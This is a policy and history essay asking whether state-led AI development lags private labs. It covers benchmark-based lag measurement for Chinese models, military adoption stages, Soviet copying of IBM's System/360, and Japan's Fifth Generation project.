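# Does state-led AI development trail private frontier labs? The record of state research programmes and the pace of military AI adoption

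## What state-led AI development means and how a lag is measured

In state-led AI development, a government chooses the goals and controls the money, machines and people used to pursue them. Governments tried this long before the 2020s. The Soviet Union planned its computer industry centrally, and Japan's trade ministry organised a national programme for intelligent computers in the 1980s. Today China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates all have official plans for AI and fund it with public money. But the most capable systems have come from private companies, nearly all of them American. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in data running to the end of 2025 that American developers had built every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

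Whether state direction causes such delays is a separate question from how soon armed forces start using a good model, because a military that can buy or download a foreign model does not have to wait for a domestic laboratory to build one.

### Four roles of a state

Governments take part in AI in at least four ways, and a country can take up some of them while leaving the others alone.

- An owner runs the laboratory. The Chinese state almost certainly stands behind the Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a security company's study, but private firms build most of China's leading models.
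- A funder pays, and may leave the decisions to others. A Chinese state fund for computer chips held minority stakes in at least 74 semiconductor companies in early 2023, and Washington earmarked $11.2 billion for research in AI and information technology in its 2025 budget while private companies built the leading American models.
- A planner sets goals, including for organisations it does not own. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that China would become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it wrote industry and universities into the plan alongside state institutes.
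- A customer buys the finished product. A defence ministry that subscribes to a company's chatbot plays this part even if it never paid for the research and has no say in the next version.

A state-run laboratory is one that a government owns, funds and sets goals for. State-led development also includes work by private companies whose goals and main resources come from the government. Government purchasing alone does not count as state-led development, although a government that buys enough can steer an industry.

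Some developers are hard to classify as state-led or private. DeepSeek is a private Chinese company whose chatbot startled investors in January 2025. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, the economists Guo and Xu (2026) argue that the Communist Party commands even private firms, and they treat DeepSeek as a product of the party-state's power to mobilise resources. Recorded Future lists it among private-sector developers that benefit from a supportive government. Whether DeepSeek's success counts as evidence for state leadership or for private enterprise may therefore depend on which description a reader accepts.

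### Models, chips and copying

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model can drop out of this group without getting worse. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that the model had fallen to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models.

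Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Guo and Xu call it the most fundamental input, since it limits how many new methods a laboratory can invent and try. For that reason the United States has imposed export controls (legal limits on sales abroad), mainly on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A Chinese company may be able to avoid these controls by renting the same chips in a data centre elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, and cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) postponed releases as a result.

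Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numerical values set in training, and run and adapt the model on their own machines. Users of a closed model can reach it only through an interface that the developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, cut them off or withdraw the model. A foreign army can therefore have an open-weight model on the day of its release.

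Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of deliberately distilling American models on a large scale. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. The practice makes a short lag harder to interpret, because a laboratory that catches up by learning from a rival's outputs has the capability but may not be able to keep pace if the rival shuts off access.

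### How evaluators turn test scores into months

A lag is the number of months between when a capability first appears anywhere and when it appears in a given country or laboratory. Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they give many models the same benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and look for equal scores.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses the simplest procedure to compare open-weight with closed models. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months.

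The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a statistical method from educational testing that combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model with capability θ has a σ(θ − δ) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The chance is one half when capability equals difficulty and rises towards certainty as capability increases. On this scale, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 had roughly fourteen times V4 Pro's odds on a given task. The evaluators measured the lag by finding an earlier American model that had performed about as well as V4 Pro, which was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

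The measured lag depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. Estimates also vary by benchmark for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Z.ai model that the American evaluator CAISI examined in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and for Kimi K3, whose lag the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 calculated on two rival indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

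| Model | Test | Months behind American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall capability | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks on networks | nearly 7 | AISI |
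| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

Part of the scatter in lag estimates probably comes from training to the test. Developers can see public benchmarks, and their models may have been trained on the questions or close variants of them. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Another part comes from the mix of skills tested. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index falls on agent tasks and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best American models at building web pages. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of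 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The network attack is surely the more relevant test for a question about military power, though unlike a war it had no active defenders.

Tests can also be too easy to separate the models. V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of mathematics competition problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Chinese models trailed by just 3% on the LiveBench ranking, but this was a difference in scores (81.1 against 83.4), and a small difference near the top of a scale may take a long time to close.

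The measured lag also depends on the method and direction of comparison. Because capability rises in jumps with each release, a follower's score usually falls between those of two older American models. An analyst can either report the lag as an interval or fit smooth trend lines through both countries' releases. For Kimi K3 on the Epoch index, the interval is 4.4 to 5.3 months and the trend lines give 6.1. Nearly all published figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A defence planner usually wants to know how long the follower will need to reach the level of today's best model, which can only be forecast. For two Chinese laboratories, scaling01 forecast almost nine months.

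All of these calculations use public release dates, although a lag is defined as starting from the first appearance anywhere. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes a growing stock of models that companies keep in-house. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model with gold-medal skill in competition mathematics that it did not plan to release for months. Anthropic's staff could use a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, although the early version may have differed from the later one. Counting from internal use would add six weeks to the lag of any developer that later matches it. Public data could also overstate the lag of a state-run laboratory that works in secret, because its publications and public benchmarks would not reveal how close it is to the frontier.

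A quoted lag can cover a narrower range of abilities than its wording suggests. Tom's Hardware reported a "six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a leading American model, crediting Epoch AI. The figure appears to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only hacking ability.

### The stages of military adoption

Adoption delay is the number of months between a model or component becoming obtainable and its regular use by a military. It is measured from a different date than a lag, and a country with a longer lag can have a shorter adoption delay. If one country matches the frontier after seven months and its army needs three more to put the model to work, its units will have the capability well before those of a country that built the original and then spent two years on procurement.

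Adoption usually passes through five stages:

1. Experiment: researchers or officers try a model on a military problem and perhaps publish a paper.
2. Request: the military issues a request for proposal (RFP), a published notice that asks suppliers to bid.
3. Contract: it names a winning supplier, often in a contract award notice.
4. Use in the field: units rely on the system in their ordinary work.
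5. Changed doctrine: the military rewrites its manuals, training and organisation to suit the new tool.

Adoption delay ends when a system is used in the field. Most documents available to outsiders date from earlier steps, and a project can end at any step. An experiment may fail, a tender may attract no acceptable bid, a supplier may deliver late, or soldiers may not use the delivered software because it is slow or they distrust it. If half of all projects survived each step (an invented rate, for illustration), 100 experiments would lead to 50 requests, 25 contracts and about 12 systems in use. Counting every experiment as an adoption would then overstate adoption by a factor of eight.

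In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds that commentators throughout the American debate about China mistake stated ambition, most often from central policy documents, for actual capability. American leaders relied for years on inaccurate data about Soviet missiles, until satellite images gave them reliable figures in 1961. Recorded Future compares present fears about Chinese AI to that "missile gap".

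Undercounting is just as possible. Armed forces publish tenders because they need bidders, but they have strong reasons to hide what works in combat, so a lack of public information about the later stages proves little. Soldiers can also download an open-weight model onto their unit's computers and use it in the field without any request or contract for an analyst to find.

### The arguments about state leadership

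An old objection to state leadership is that nobody can tell in advance which line of research will succeed. Markets spread this risk across many firms that try different approaches, most of which fail, whereas a ministry that must choose one approach puts the whole national effort at risk. Guo and Xu make a similar case about China, arguing that capital flows into state-directed projects at the expense of open-ended discovery. If they are right, state programmes should tend to stay with a method after the rest of the field has moved on.

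State-led programmes may also be slower to stop failing projects. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied socialist enterprises, used the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of a firm that expects the state to cover its losses. Its managers have little reason to fear failure, and the officials who backed it have good reason not to admit failure, so money keeps going to projects that a private investor would have closed. Private investors can tolerate losses too. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea thinks China's AI companies may go without profits until 2030, and investors are still funding them. But if Kornai's argument holds, private investors, unlike the state, eventually run out of patience or money.

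Political loyalty also distorts information. Where careers depend on pleasing superiors, laboratory directors will report success and their superiors will pass it upward, until the people who set the budget know less about the work than the engineers do. If this is happening, a model's performance in outside tests should fall well short of its official description. Private companies also make their products look better than they are, as DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks shows, but their customers can switch to a competitor.

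But a state can pool resources. If training a frontier model takes more chips than any one domestic company owns, a government can gather them in one place. Even Guo and Xu grant that a party-state can mobilise enough to produce isolated triumphs such as Sputnik. A government also needs no revenue from a laboratory, so it can fund ten years of work with no product in sight. This is an advantage of the soft budget constraint, though whether the funding proves patient or wasteful may depend on whether the project was a good one to begin with.

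The last argument is that followers can catch up by copying. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron observed that countries which industrialised late could borrow technology that others had already paid to develop, and that in the most backward of them, such as Tsarist Russia, the state supplied the capital that private investors could not. Copying suits a planner because most of the uncertainty about what will work has gone. scaling01 similarly argues that catching up in AI is easier because the frontier shows the general direction for improvement. This explains how a state might keep its lag short, but gives no reason to expect it to lead. It also depends on the leaders leaving something to copy, whether published research, open weights or a chatbot available to any paying user.

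## Soviet computing and the decision to copy IBM

Until the late 1960s, Soviet institutes mostly designed their own computers. After that, Soviet planners put their main civilian effort into copying an American product line, IBM's System/360. The state owned the laboratories and factories in both periods.

### Strong early machines

Soviet computing began close behind Britain and the United States. Sergei Lebedev's team started work on the MESM in 1948 and had it running in 1951. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes it as the first computer in continental Europe to store its program in memory. The first British machine of this type had run two years earlier, and the first American ones one year earlier. In 1953 the USSR became the third country to put a computer into serial production.

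The gap widened when American companies discovered that computers could do office work. Firms such as IBM already sold typewriters and punchcard calculators, so they had salesmen, service staff and many customers. The Soviet Union had no such industry, and its engineers kept using computers mainly for scientific calculation. The armed forces were an important customer, but they did not press hard for better machines. A transistor version of their standard computer, the M-20, appeared only in late 1964, and factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two models in about 15 years. IBM built over 14,000 of its comparable 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had more powerful computers sooner if it had wanted them. If so, part of the early gap reflects priorities rather than ability.

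The best Soviet machine of the 1960s was the BESM-6, also from Lebedev's institute. No other Soviet computer in serial production came within a factor of ten of its processor speed until 1973. Accounts differ on how close it came to the best Western machines. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a popular history, the fastest computers in the world, built by the American company Control Data, were only a little over twice as fast. Goodman matches its processor with a lesser Control Data model and places it well below the company's 6600 of 1963–64. He adds that slow memory and unreliable peripherals (printers, disks and tape drives) held the system back, so "near the state of the art" is a fair description of the processor but generous for the computer as a whole.

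Factories had also built few of them, just over 150 by 1977. A census in January 1970 counted 5,500 working computers of all kinds in the Soviet Union, 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States.

### Rival ministries and the 1967 resolution

Soviet computers could seldom run each other's programs. The Ministry of the Radio Industry made several unrelated lines, and a second ministry, for instruments and automation, made its own. Users had to do their own repairs and modified their machines as they went, so a program written for one computer could fail on another of the same model.

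IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, a family of computers it announced in 1964. Customers could run their existing programs unchanged on any larger model. IBM had built more than 35,000 of the machines by 1970. The Radio Ministry's own compatible family, the Ural-10 series, reached perhaps 1,000 machines in seven years and was poorly suited to office work. The instruments ministry tried copying the System/360's instruction set, the basic commands a processor obeys, but the circuits available to it were not good enough.

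Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, warned that the Soviet Union trailed the United States by a factor of 22 in computer output and 65 in computing power. On 30 December 1967 the Council of Ministers adopted secret resolution No. 1180-420 on developing and producing computers.

Historians and memoir writers have often treated this resolution as the order that ended independent Soviet design. In her master's thesis, *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) follows the historian Anne Fitzpatrick in calling it the "make-or-take" decision, by which the state turned from domestic research to foreign licences and hardware. She quotes Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, as saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one."

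The full text became available to researchers in 2025, and it does not fit this reading. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) found in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* that the government had ordered more domestic machines. Three ministries were to build 4,291 computers in 1968–70, and the production lists include twenty types. Output was to rise from 432 million roubles in 1968 to 2,100 million in 1975, supplied by dozens of new and rebuilt factories. Foreign purchases were small by comparison, with 3 to 4 million roubles in hard currency for samples of chip-making equipment, along with talks about licences for peripherals.

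Ministry plans of the same period also called for a series of compatible machines called Ryad (Russian for "row" or "series"), which meant cloning the IBM System/360. Bodrova and colleagues blame the cloning for the slow decline of home-grown designs. But the government was also failing to carry out the rest of its plan. In June 1969 a Party official, Ivan Serbin, reported that funding had fallen to little more than a third of the agreed sum, and that builders had finished 90,000 of the 126,000 square metres of floor space due in 1968. Independent design may therefore have declined as much from lack of money as from the decision to copy IBM.

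### Why the planners chose IBM

Historians cannot yet read the papers officials used to draft the resolution, so they infer its motives from memoranda that scientists and ministers sent to the Party leadership. In *How IBM Won* (2025), Bodrova and Kalinov conclude that by 1967 the leaders accepted that every earlier attempt to speed up the industry had failed. The leaders compared proposals from various ministries, each arguing for its own interests, and chose a familiar approach. They ignored alternatives from prominent scientists and underrated the industry's importance.

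The choice still had advantages. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of years of labour on software for the System/360, and a machine with the same instruction set could in principle run all of it. Much of the documentation was public. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put even more weight on the lower risk, because planners who had been disappointed by their own family of compatible computers were choosing the most successful design on the market.

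A common design would also let the alliance's armies share equipment and programs for command and communications. Some allies preferred a design from within the bloc, partly out of national pride, but East Germany was already copying IBM and argued for IBM's architecture. In 1969 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the Soviet Union in a commission to develop the Unified System of computers, abbreviated in Russian as ES EVM.

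The date of the decision to copy IBM is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Academy official leaked the decision about ten years before his article, whereas the official history dates it to December 1969. The commitment appears to have been gradual, with several groups adapting IBM designs before the governments agreed to do so together.

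### The lag in dates and numbers

Serial production of the first two ES models began in late 1972, eight years after IBM announced the System/360. Prototypes had appeared in 1971, but the Minsk factory took back its first small batch for redesign within two months. By 1972 IBM was already selling the next generation, the System/370. Ryad-2, the bloc's counterpart to the System/370, went into production in the late 1970s.

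The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which American and Soviet-bloc customers first received equivalent civilian products.

| Product | Estimated Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes (Ryad-1 and Ryad-2) | 7 to 8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
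| Supercomputers | at least 9 years; the USSR had none |

Comparing first deliveries understates the lag of a country that makes only a few machines. The CIA added about four years to the mainframe figure to allow for quantity, quality and cost, bringing it to 11 or 12 years. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), the bloc built about 1,700 Ryads in 1971–75, or 10 to 15% of what its planners had apparently expected. The machines also fell short of their specifications. The small ES-1020 ran at 15,000 to 17,000 operations a second instead of the planned 20,000, and it typically came with a quarter of the planned memory.

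These figures come from a rival's intelligence service, which pieced them together from trade fairs, visitors, emigrants and Soviet catalogues and could easily have exaggerated or missed things. But Keldysh and Serbin were giving Soviet leaders an equally bleak account in secret, so the general picture is probably right.

The forecasts have proved less accurate. In 1980 the CIA expected the bloc's general-purpose computers of the late 1980s to match Western models of the early 1970s, which would have roughly doubled a lag of about seven years. Five years later its analysts found that the mainframe gap, measured by first deliveries, was the same for Ryad-2 as for Ryad-1, though they still expected it to widen soon.

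### Why copying kept the gap open

A country that copies foreign products lags by the time it waits to see which product succeeds plus the time it takes to reproduce it. Soviet planners decided to copy the System/360 sometime between 1967 and 1969, three to five years after IBM announced it, and needed another three to five years to get a copy into production. Even if copying had taken only two years, the lag would have been at least five years.

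Goodman judged that the Ryad effort to copy IBM's computers took as long as IBM had needed to develop the originals, and Western experts thought the same of the operating systems. An industry that copies products no faster than the leader replaces them cannot narrow the gap. Copying faster can narrow it, but the industry will still be making products that the leader has already sold. Goodman concluded that the Soviet industry had little choice but to wait and see what the Americans did before taking its next step.

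Components caused much of the delay. Soviet engineers could not reproduce IBM's circuits, so they built Ryad from a different kind of chip, modelled on a Texas Instruments series. They then had to alter that design because their factories could not make it properly. Chips were scarce until 1973, and the military had first pick of the good ones.

Published Western research could also mislead designers who had no contact with the factories using it. The designers of the large ES-1050 chose circuit boards with twelve layers, apparently because American articles had praised such boards. American companies had run into trouble making them and rarely used more than four layers for similar circuits. The Soviet Union also bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, a durable but expensive way to store data. The Japanese company handed it over in December 1976, the year it stopped making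 the product itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were too poor.

The free software took a lot of work to use. IBM's mainframes relied on microcode, a layer of tiny instructions tied to the exact timing of their circuits. The Soviet machines had different circuits, so IBM's microcode was almost useless and Soviet programmers had to write their own. They got adapted versions of IBM's operating systems to work, although some operators needed English dictionaries to understand the messages. Many application programs needed more memory than a Ryad had, or were designed for American business practices.

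East Germany did better than its partners. Its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and American engineers who examined the machine called it highly reliable. The East Germans had spent at least 7,000 person-years taking an IBM computer apart and measuring it, and they had good access to West German firms and Western parts. Western export controls made such access harder for everyone else, and Cappiello argues that the controls widened the gap far more than anyone had anticipated. But the controls can hardly explain the trouble with software, which was available from thousands of IBM customers around the world and which Goodman thought impossible to withhold.

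Finally, Soviet computing lacked feedback from users. American manufacturers improved their computers largely because customers complained and could take their business elsewhere. A Soviet factory earned its bonuses mainly by meeting a quota of processors, and planners chose its customers, so its managers had little reason to provide printers, spare parts or repairs. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its ES-1020 in a room without air conditioning for three years, where it overheated and ran for three hours a day instead of the required fifteen.

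By copying IBM, the Soviet Union got the improvements IBM had made in response to American customers' complaints, but several years late. Goodman suggested that American users might have as much influence on Soviet computer decisions as Soviet users did. Launching the first satellite had shown that the Soviet state could concentrate its best people on a single goal, but useful computers depended on thousands of ordinary offices and factories wanting them and being able to report what was wrong with them.

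### The military's separate machines

Ryad was the most visible part of the Soviet computer industry but made up under a fifth of its output by value in 1975. Much of the rest was special-purpose machines for weapons and industrial control. The armed forces used dedicated computers for tasks such as missile guidance and airborne navigation, and factories in Vilnius, Minsk, Moscow and Zagorsk worked on military models. In 1977 one plant was making a special version of the Nairi-4 minicomputer for the military, with gold contacts and plated-wire memory, which keeps its contents without power and resists radiation.

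How well the military computers worked is hard to establish. Goodman admitted that Western observers knew very little about their performance, and the CIA inferred military capability mostly from civilian products. That method could overstate the military lag, since the armed forces got better parts and better service than anyone else.

Soviet designers sometimes worked around poor components. Their long-range missiles carried three computers doing the same job, so that two could cover if one failed, while the American Minuteman missile carried only one. Individual Soviet computers failed in test flights, but up to 1985 the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the set as a whole. This suggests that a long lag in components need not reduce a weapon's performance if the computing task is fixed and small.

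Some tasks, such as tracking many incoming warheads or running a command network from large databases in real time, need as much computing speed as possible. The CIA had "reasonable confidence" that the Soviet Union had cancelled, delayed or weakened systems of this kind because it lacked fast computers, though the agency inferred this from the hardware, not from knowledge of particular projects. It did not expect Ryads to be used for complex command tasks before the 1980s.

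The fastest Soviet designs came from outside the Ryad programme, which is relevant to Sulim's verdict that copying IBM was the wrong path. The Elbrus-1, from Lebedev's old institute, resembled an American Burroughs computer of 1970 internally but was much more ambitious, with up to ten processors working together. Emigrants often said it was built for missile defence. The institute's factories had been making five to ten a year since 1979, about the rate at which the American company Cray sold supercomputers. But nearly all the Elbrus machines that one source knew of had a single processor, possibly because the software for running several did not work. The successor, Elbrus-2, was meant to be the first Soviet supercomputer. In September 1983, seven years after Cray delivered its first, a Soviet scientist said that none had yet been produced.

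Elbrus had a gifted team, a military purpose and no obligation to imitate IBM, so if the independent route had been better, the advantage should have appeared there. But Elbrus ended up about as late as the IBM clones. Copying IBM could also work. Goodman points out that Japanese companies used IBM's architecture to win over IBM's customers, and had more success with this strategy than anyone.

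## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

Japan had benefited from copying, and by the late 1970s officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which steered much of the country's industrial policy, thought Japan had caught up in computers. Foreign critics complained that Japan relied on other people's ideas and contributed none of its own. MITI responded with a project to build a new kind of computer.

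### A plan for a new kind of machine

A committee of academics, company engineers and government researchers met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to choose a target. Engineers had defined earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips, but the fifth was to be defined by what it did. According to Kahaner (1993), who relays the project researcher Koichi Furukawa's account in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, the committee planned a prototype in which about a thousand processors would work together to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. It was to make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second, at a time when a typical workstation managed about 100,000.

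In 1982 MITI and the manufacturers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to carry out the project. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from a government laboratory and borrowed young engineers from competing companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the staff at around 100 engineers and the cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. MITI paid the whole research budget but had to negotiate the amount each year with the Ministry of Finance. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the prototype. MITI later added a year, and the project closed in March 1993.

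The project was state-led, even though private companies employed most of the researchers. It was also small, costing about 7 billion yen a year from 1989 to 1991, while Japan's electronics and communications industry spent about 2,150 billion yen on research in 1990. So the national industry did not depend on MITI's choice, and the manufacturers went on making conventional computers.

### The bet on logic programming

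A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose a programmer enters two facts, "Aiko is a parent of Ken" and "Ken is a parent of Yumi", and one rule, "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z". If a user then asks who Yumi's grandparent is, the computer answers "Aiko", although nobody entered that fact or wrote out the steps for finding it.

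The planners thought logic could serve both of their aims. Rules are a natural way to write down expert knowledge, and a computer can often check different parts of a rule at once on different processors. They therefore put a logic language between the hardware and the software and designed both to fit it. They began with Prolog, an existing logic language from Europe.

Prolog soon caused problems because it tries rules one after another, backing up at each dead end, and it had no way for processes running at the same time to coordinate. ICOT's researchers looked at alternatives from Britain and Israel, and in 1985 Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses. It became the core of KL1, the language for the rest of the project. A KL1 program commits to one rule whose conditions hold and never goes back to try the others. This suits parallel machines but gives up the automatic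 search that had made Prolog attractive for AI. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the researchers hoped to recover the search later, but KL1 kept its basic design to the end.

Furukawa called Ueda's language the most important achievement of the project. The American computer scientist Carl Hewitt thought the whole family of languages it belonged to was a mistake. He argues in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that ICOT misjudged the importance of programs that send each other messages, and that compilers from another tradition far outperformed ICOT's. Hewitt had invented a rival approach built on messages, so he is not a neutral judge. But he and Furukawa agree that ICOT ran into the problem early and looked for the answer inside logic programming.

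### What ICOT built and how fast it ran

ICOT first built a workstation for Prolog and then a series of parallel machines, ending with the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) in five designs. The largest had up to 512 processors. Over the decade, the hardware for one processor shrank from more than ten circuit boards to one. ICOT also wrote a complete operating system in KL1, a use few people would have expected for a logic language.

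The reported speeds were near the lower end of the planned range. In *Report on ICOT* (1992), Stickel, an American specialist in automated proof who had worked at ICOT for nine months, credited it with reaching 100 million inferences a second. Feigenbaum and Shrobe gave 150 million in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). ICOT's *What is PIM?* estimated about 250 million for the full machine on a test that joins lists together, and gave 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second for each processor. For all 512 processors, that comes to 154 to 307 million, so the 250 million may assume that every processor stayed busy.

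The unit of inference had also changed. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called the machines brilliant but warned that their inferences "may not quite be the original" ones. A KL1 step keeps no record of rules still to try, so it probably involves less work than the Prolog step the planners had in mind.

A theorem prover gave better evidence that the hardware was useful. It settled an open problem in mathematics in three hours on 256 processors, a task Stickel estimated would have taken a single processor a month. The run used 32 days of processor time, so by his estimate the machine wasted very little of its power. ICOT also wrote programs for legal reasoning, genetics and circuit design, but none got past the demonstration stage.

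### Why the manufacturers lost interest

Feigenbaum and Shrobe gave two reasons for the companies' disenchantment: ICOT had no stream of applications that computer customers found effective, and it relied entirely on a language outside the mainstream. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist whose language had helped inspire KL1, thought the applications suffered because researchers wrote them in an artificial setting, and argued that people who needed the programs should have written them. ICOT, like Soviet factories in the 1970s, lacked customers who could complain. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, suggested trying an ordinary application, such as a payroll package, so that ICOT could compare its costs and development time with those of conventional software.

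Stickel granted that special hardware ran KL1 faster than standard processors. But its makers have to spread the development cost over a few machines, while sales of a mass-market chip pay for steady improvement, until it can compete even at tasks it suits badly. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, points to the yearly speed gains of general-purpose microprocessors. As a hypothetical example, if ordinary chips double in speed every two years, a special design that is four times as fast as today's chips but takes four years to build will have no lead when it is finished.

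The special machines also kept the software from spreading. In 1992 the government offered ICOT's programs free to anyone, including foreigners, but large KL1 programs needed ICOT's own computers. A version for ordinary Unix workstations was good enough for learning the language but too slow for much else. MITI funded two more years of work, to March 1995, largely to move the software onto standard machines.

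It is odd how late anyone asked whether the project's special hardware was worth having. One contributor to the 1992 *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* noted that a comparison with stock hardware was still to come. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa) provided one in December 1994, nearly two years after the main project had closed. The first customers of a company selling such machines would have asked whether they were worth buying.

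### Failure or successful basic research?

The New York Times called the project a failure in a June 1992 story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The newspaper reported that the project had missed many of its goals and produced no technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. It explained that a path that looked wise in 1982 was at odds with the industry's direction ten years later, so Japan's patience, usually a strength, had become a liability. Fuchi told the newspaper that critics attacked the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals."

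Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the critics applied the wrong test. They argue that the project was meant to provide publicly funded basic research for the benefit of the international community, never to make industry more competitive, and that it succeeded on its own terms. Some evidence supports this. The planning committee did describe a shift from catching up to contributing to science, and ICOT published its results, often in English, and invited foreign researchers to Tokyo. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, adds that American visitors judged the work by the concerns of American AI research and did not notice that Japan's were different.

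But the planners had promised a useful machine as well as good research. Shapiro's 1982 report described the ultimate goal as systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade. Ten years later he counted that goal as achieved, but conceded that ICOT had shown its approach to be practical, not superior. For anyone deciding whether to fund such a project, the lack of proof that the approach was superior seems to me more telling than the evidence that it was practical.

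The outside evaluators who met in Tokyo in June 1992 were mostly favourable, but many had a stake in the outcome. Shapiro wrote that the workshop resembled "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, as one logic programming researcher after another praised the project and asked for its extension. Gallaire had run a European laboratory with a similar programme. The evaluators' criticisms therefore carry more weight than their compliments. Gallaire was plainly disappointed to find so little use of the technology.

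The case for the training is stronger. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, described engineers from rival companies sharing their work. He said an unusually high share of them earned doctorates and several left their employers for other companies or universities, which was rare in a country used to lifetime employment. He also admitted that manufacturers could presumably have learned chip design from a more conventional project. The research has lasted too, and *GLP* (Shapiro, 2026) presents a new concurrent logic language, this time intended for AI.

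Gallaire also defended committing to one approach. He argued that when a technology is new and poorly understood, a laboratory learns most by sticking to it and seeing the same problem from several sides. This is reasonable advice for one laboratory among many but riskier for a ministry because, as economists usually argue, planners have limited knowledge. MITI's small stake did, however, limit its potential losses. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, held that there had been no alternative to logic, since neural networks, the method behind today's AI, were "a good seven years away".

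### The American reply

The Japanese plan caused alarm abroad. Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded several AI companies, campaigned for a national response, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice ICOT's budget. DARPA set the goals but built no central institute. By 1985 it funded 92 projects at 60 institutions, half of them in industry and the rest in universities and government laboratories.

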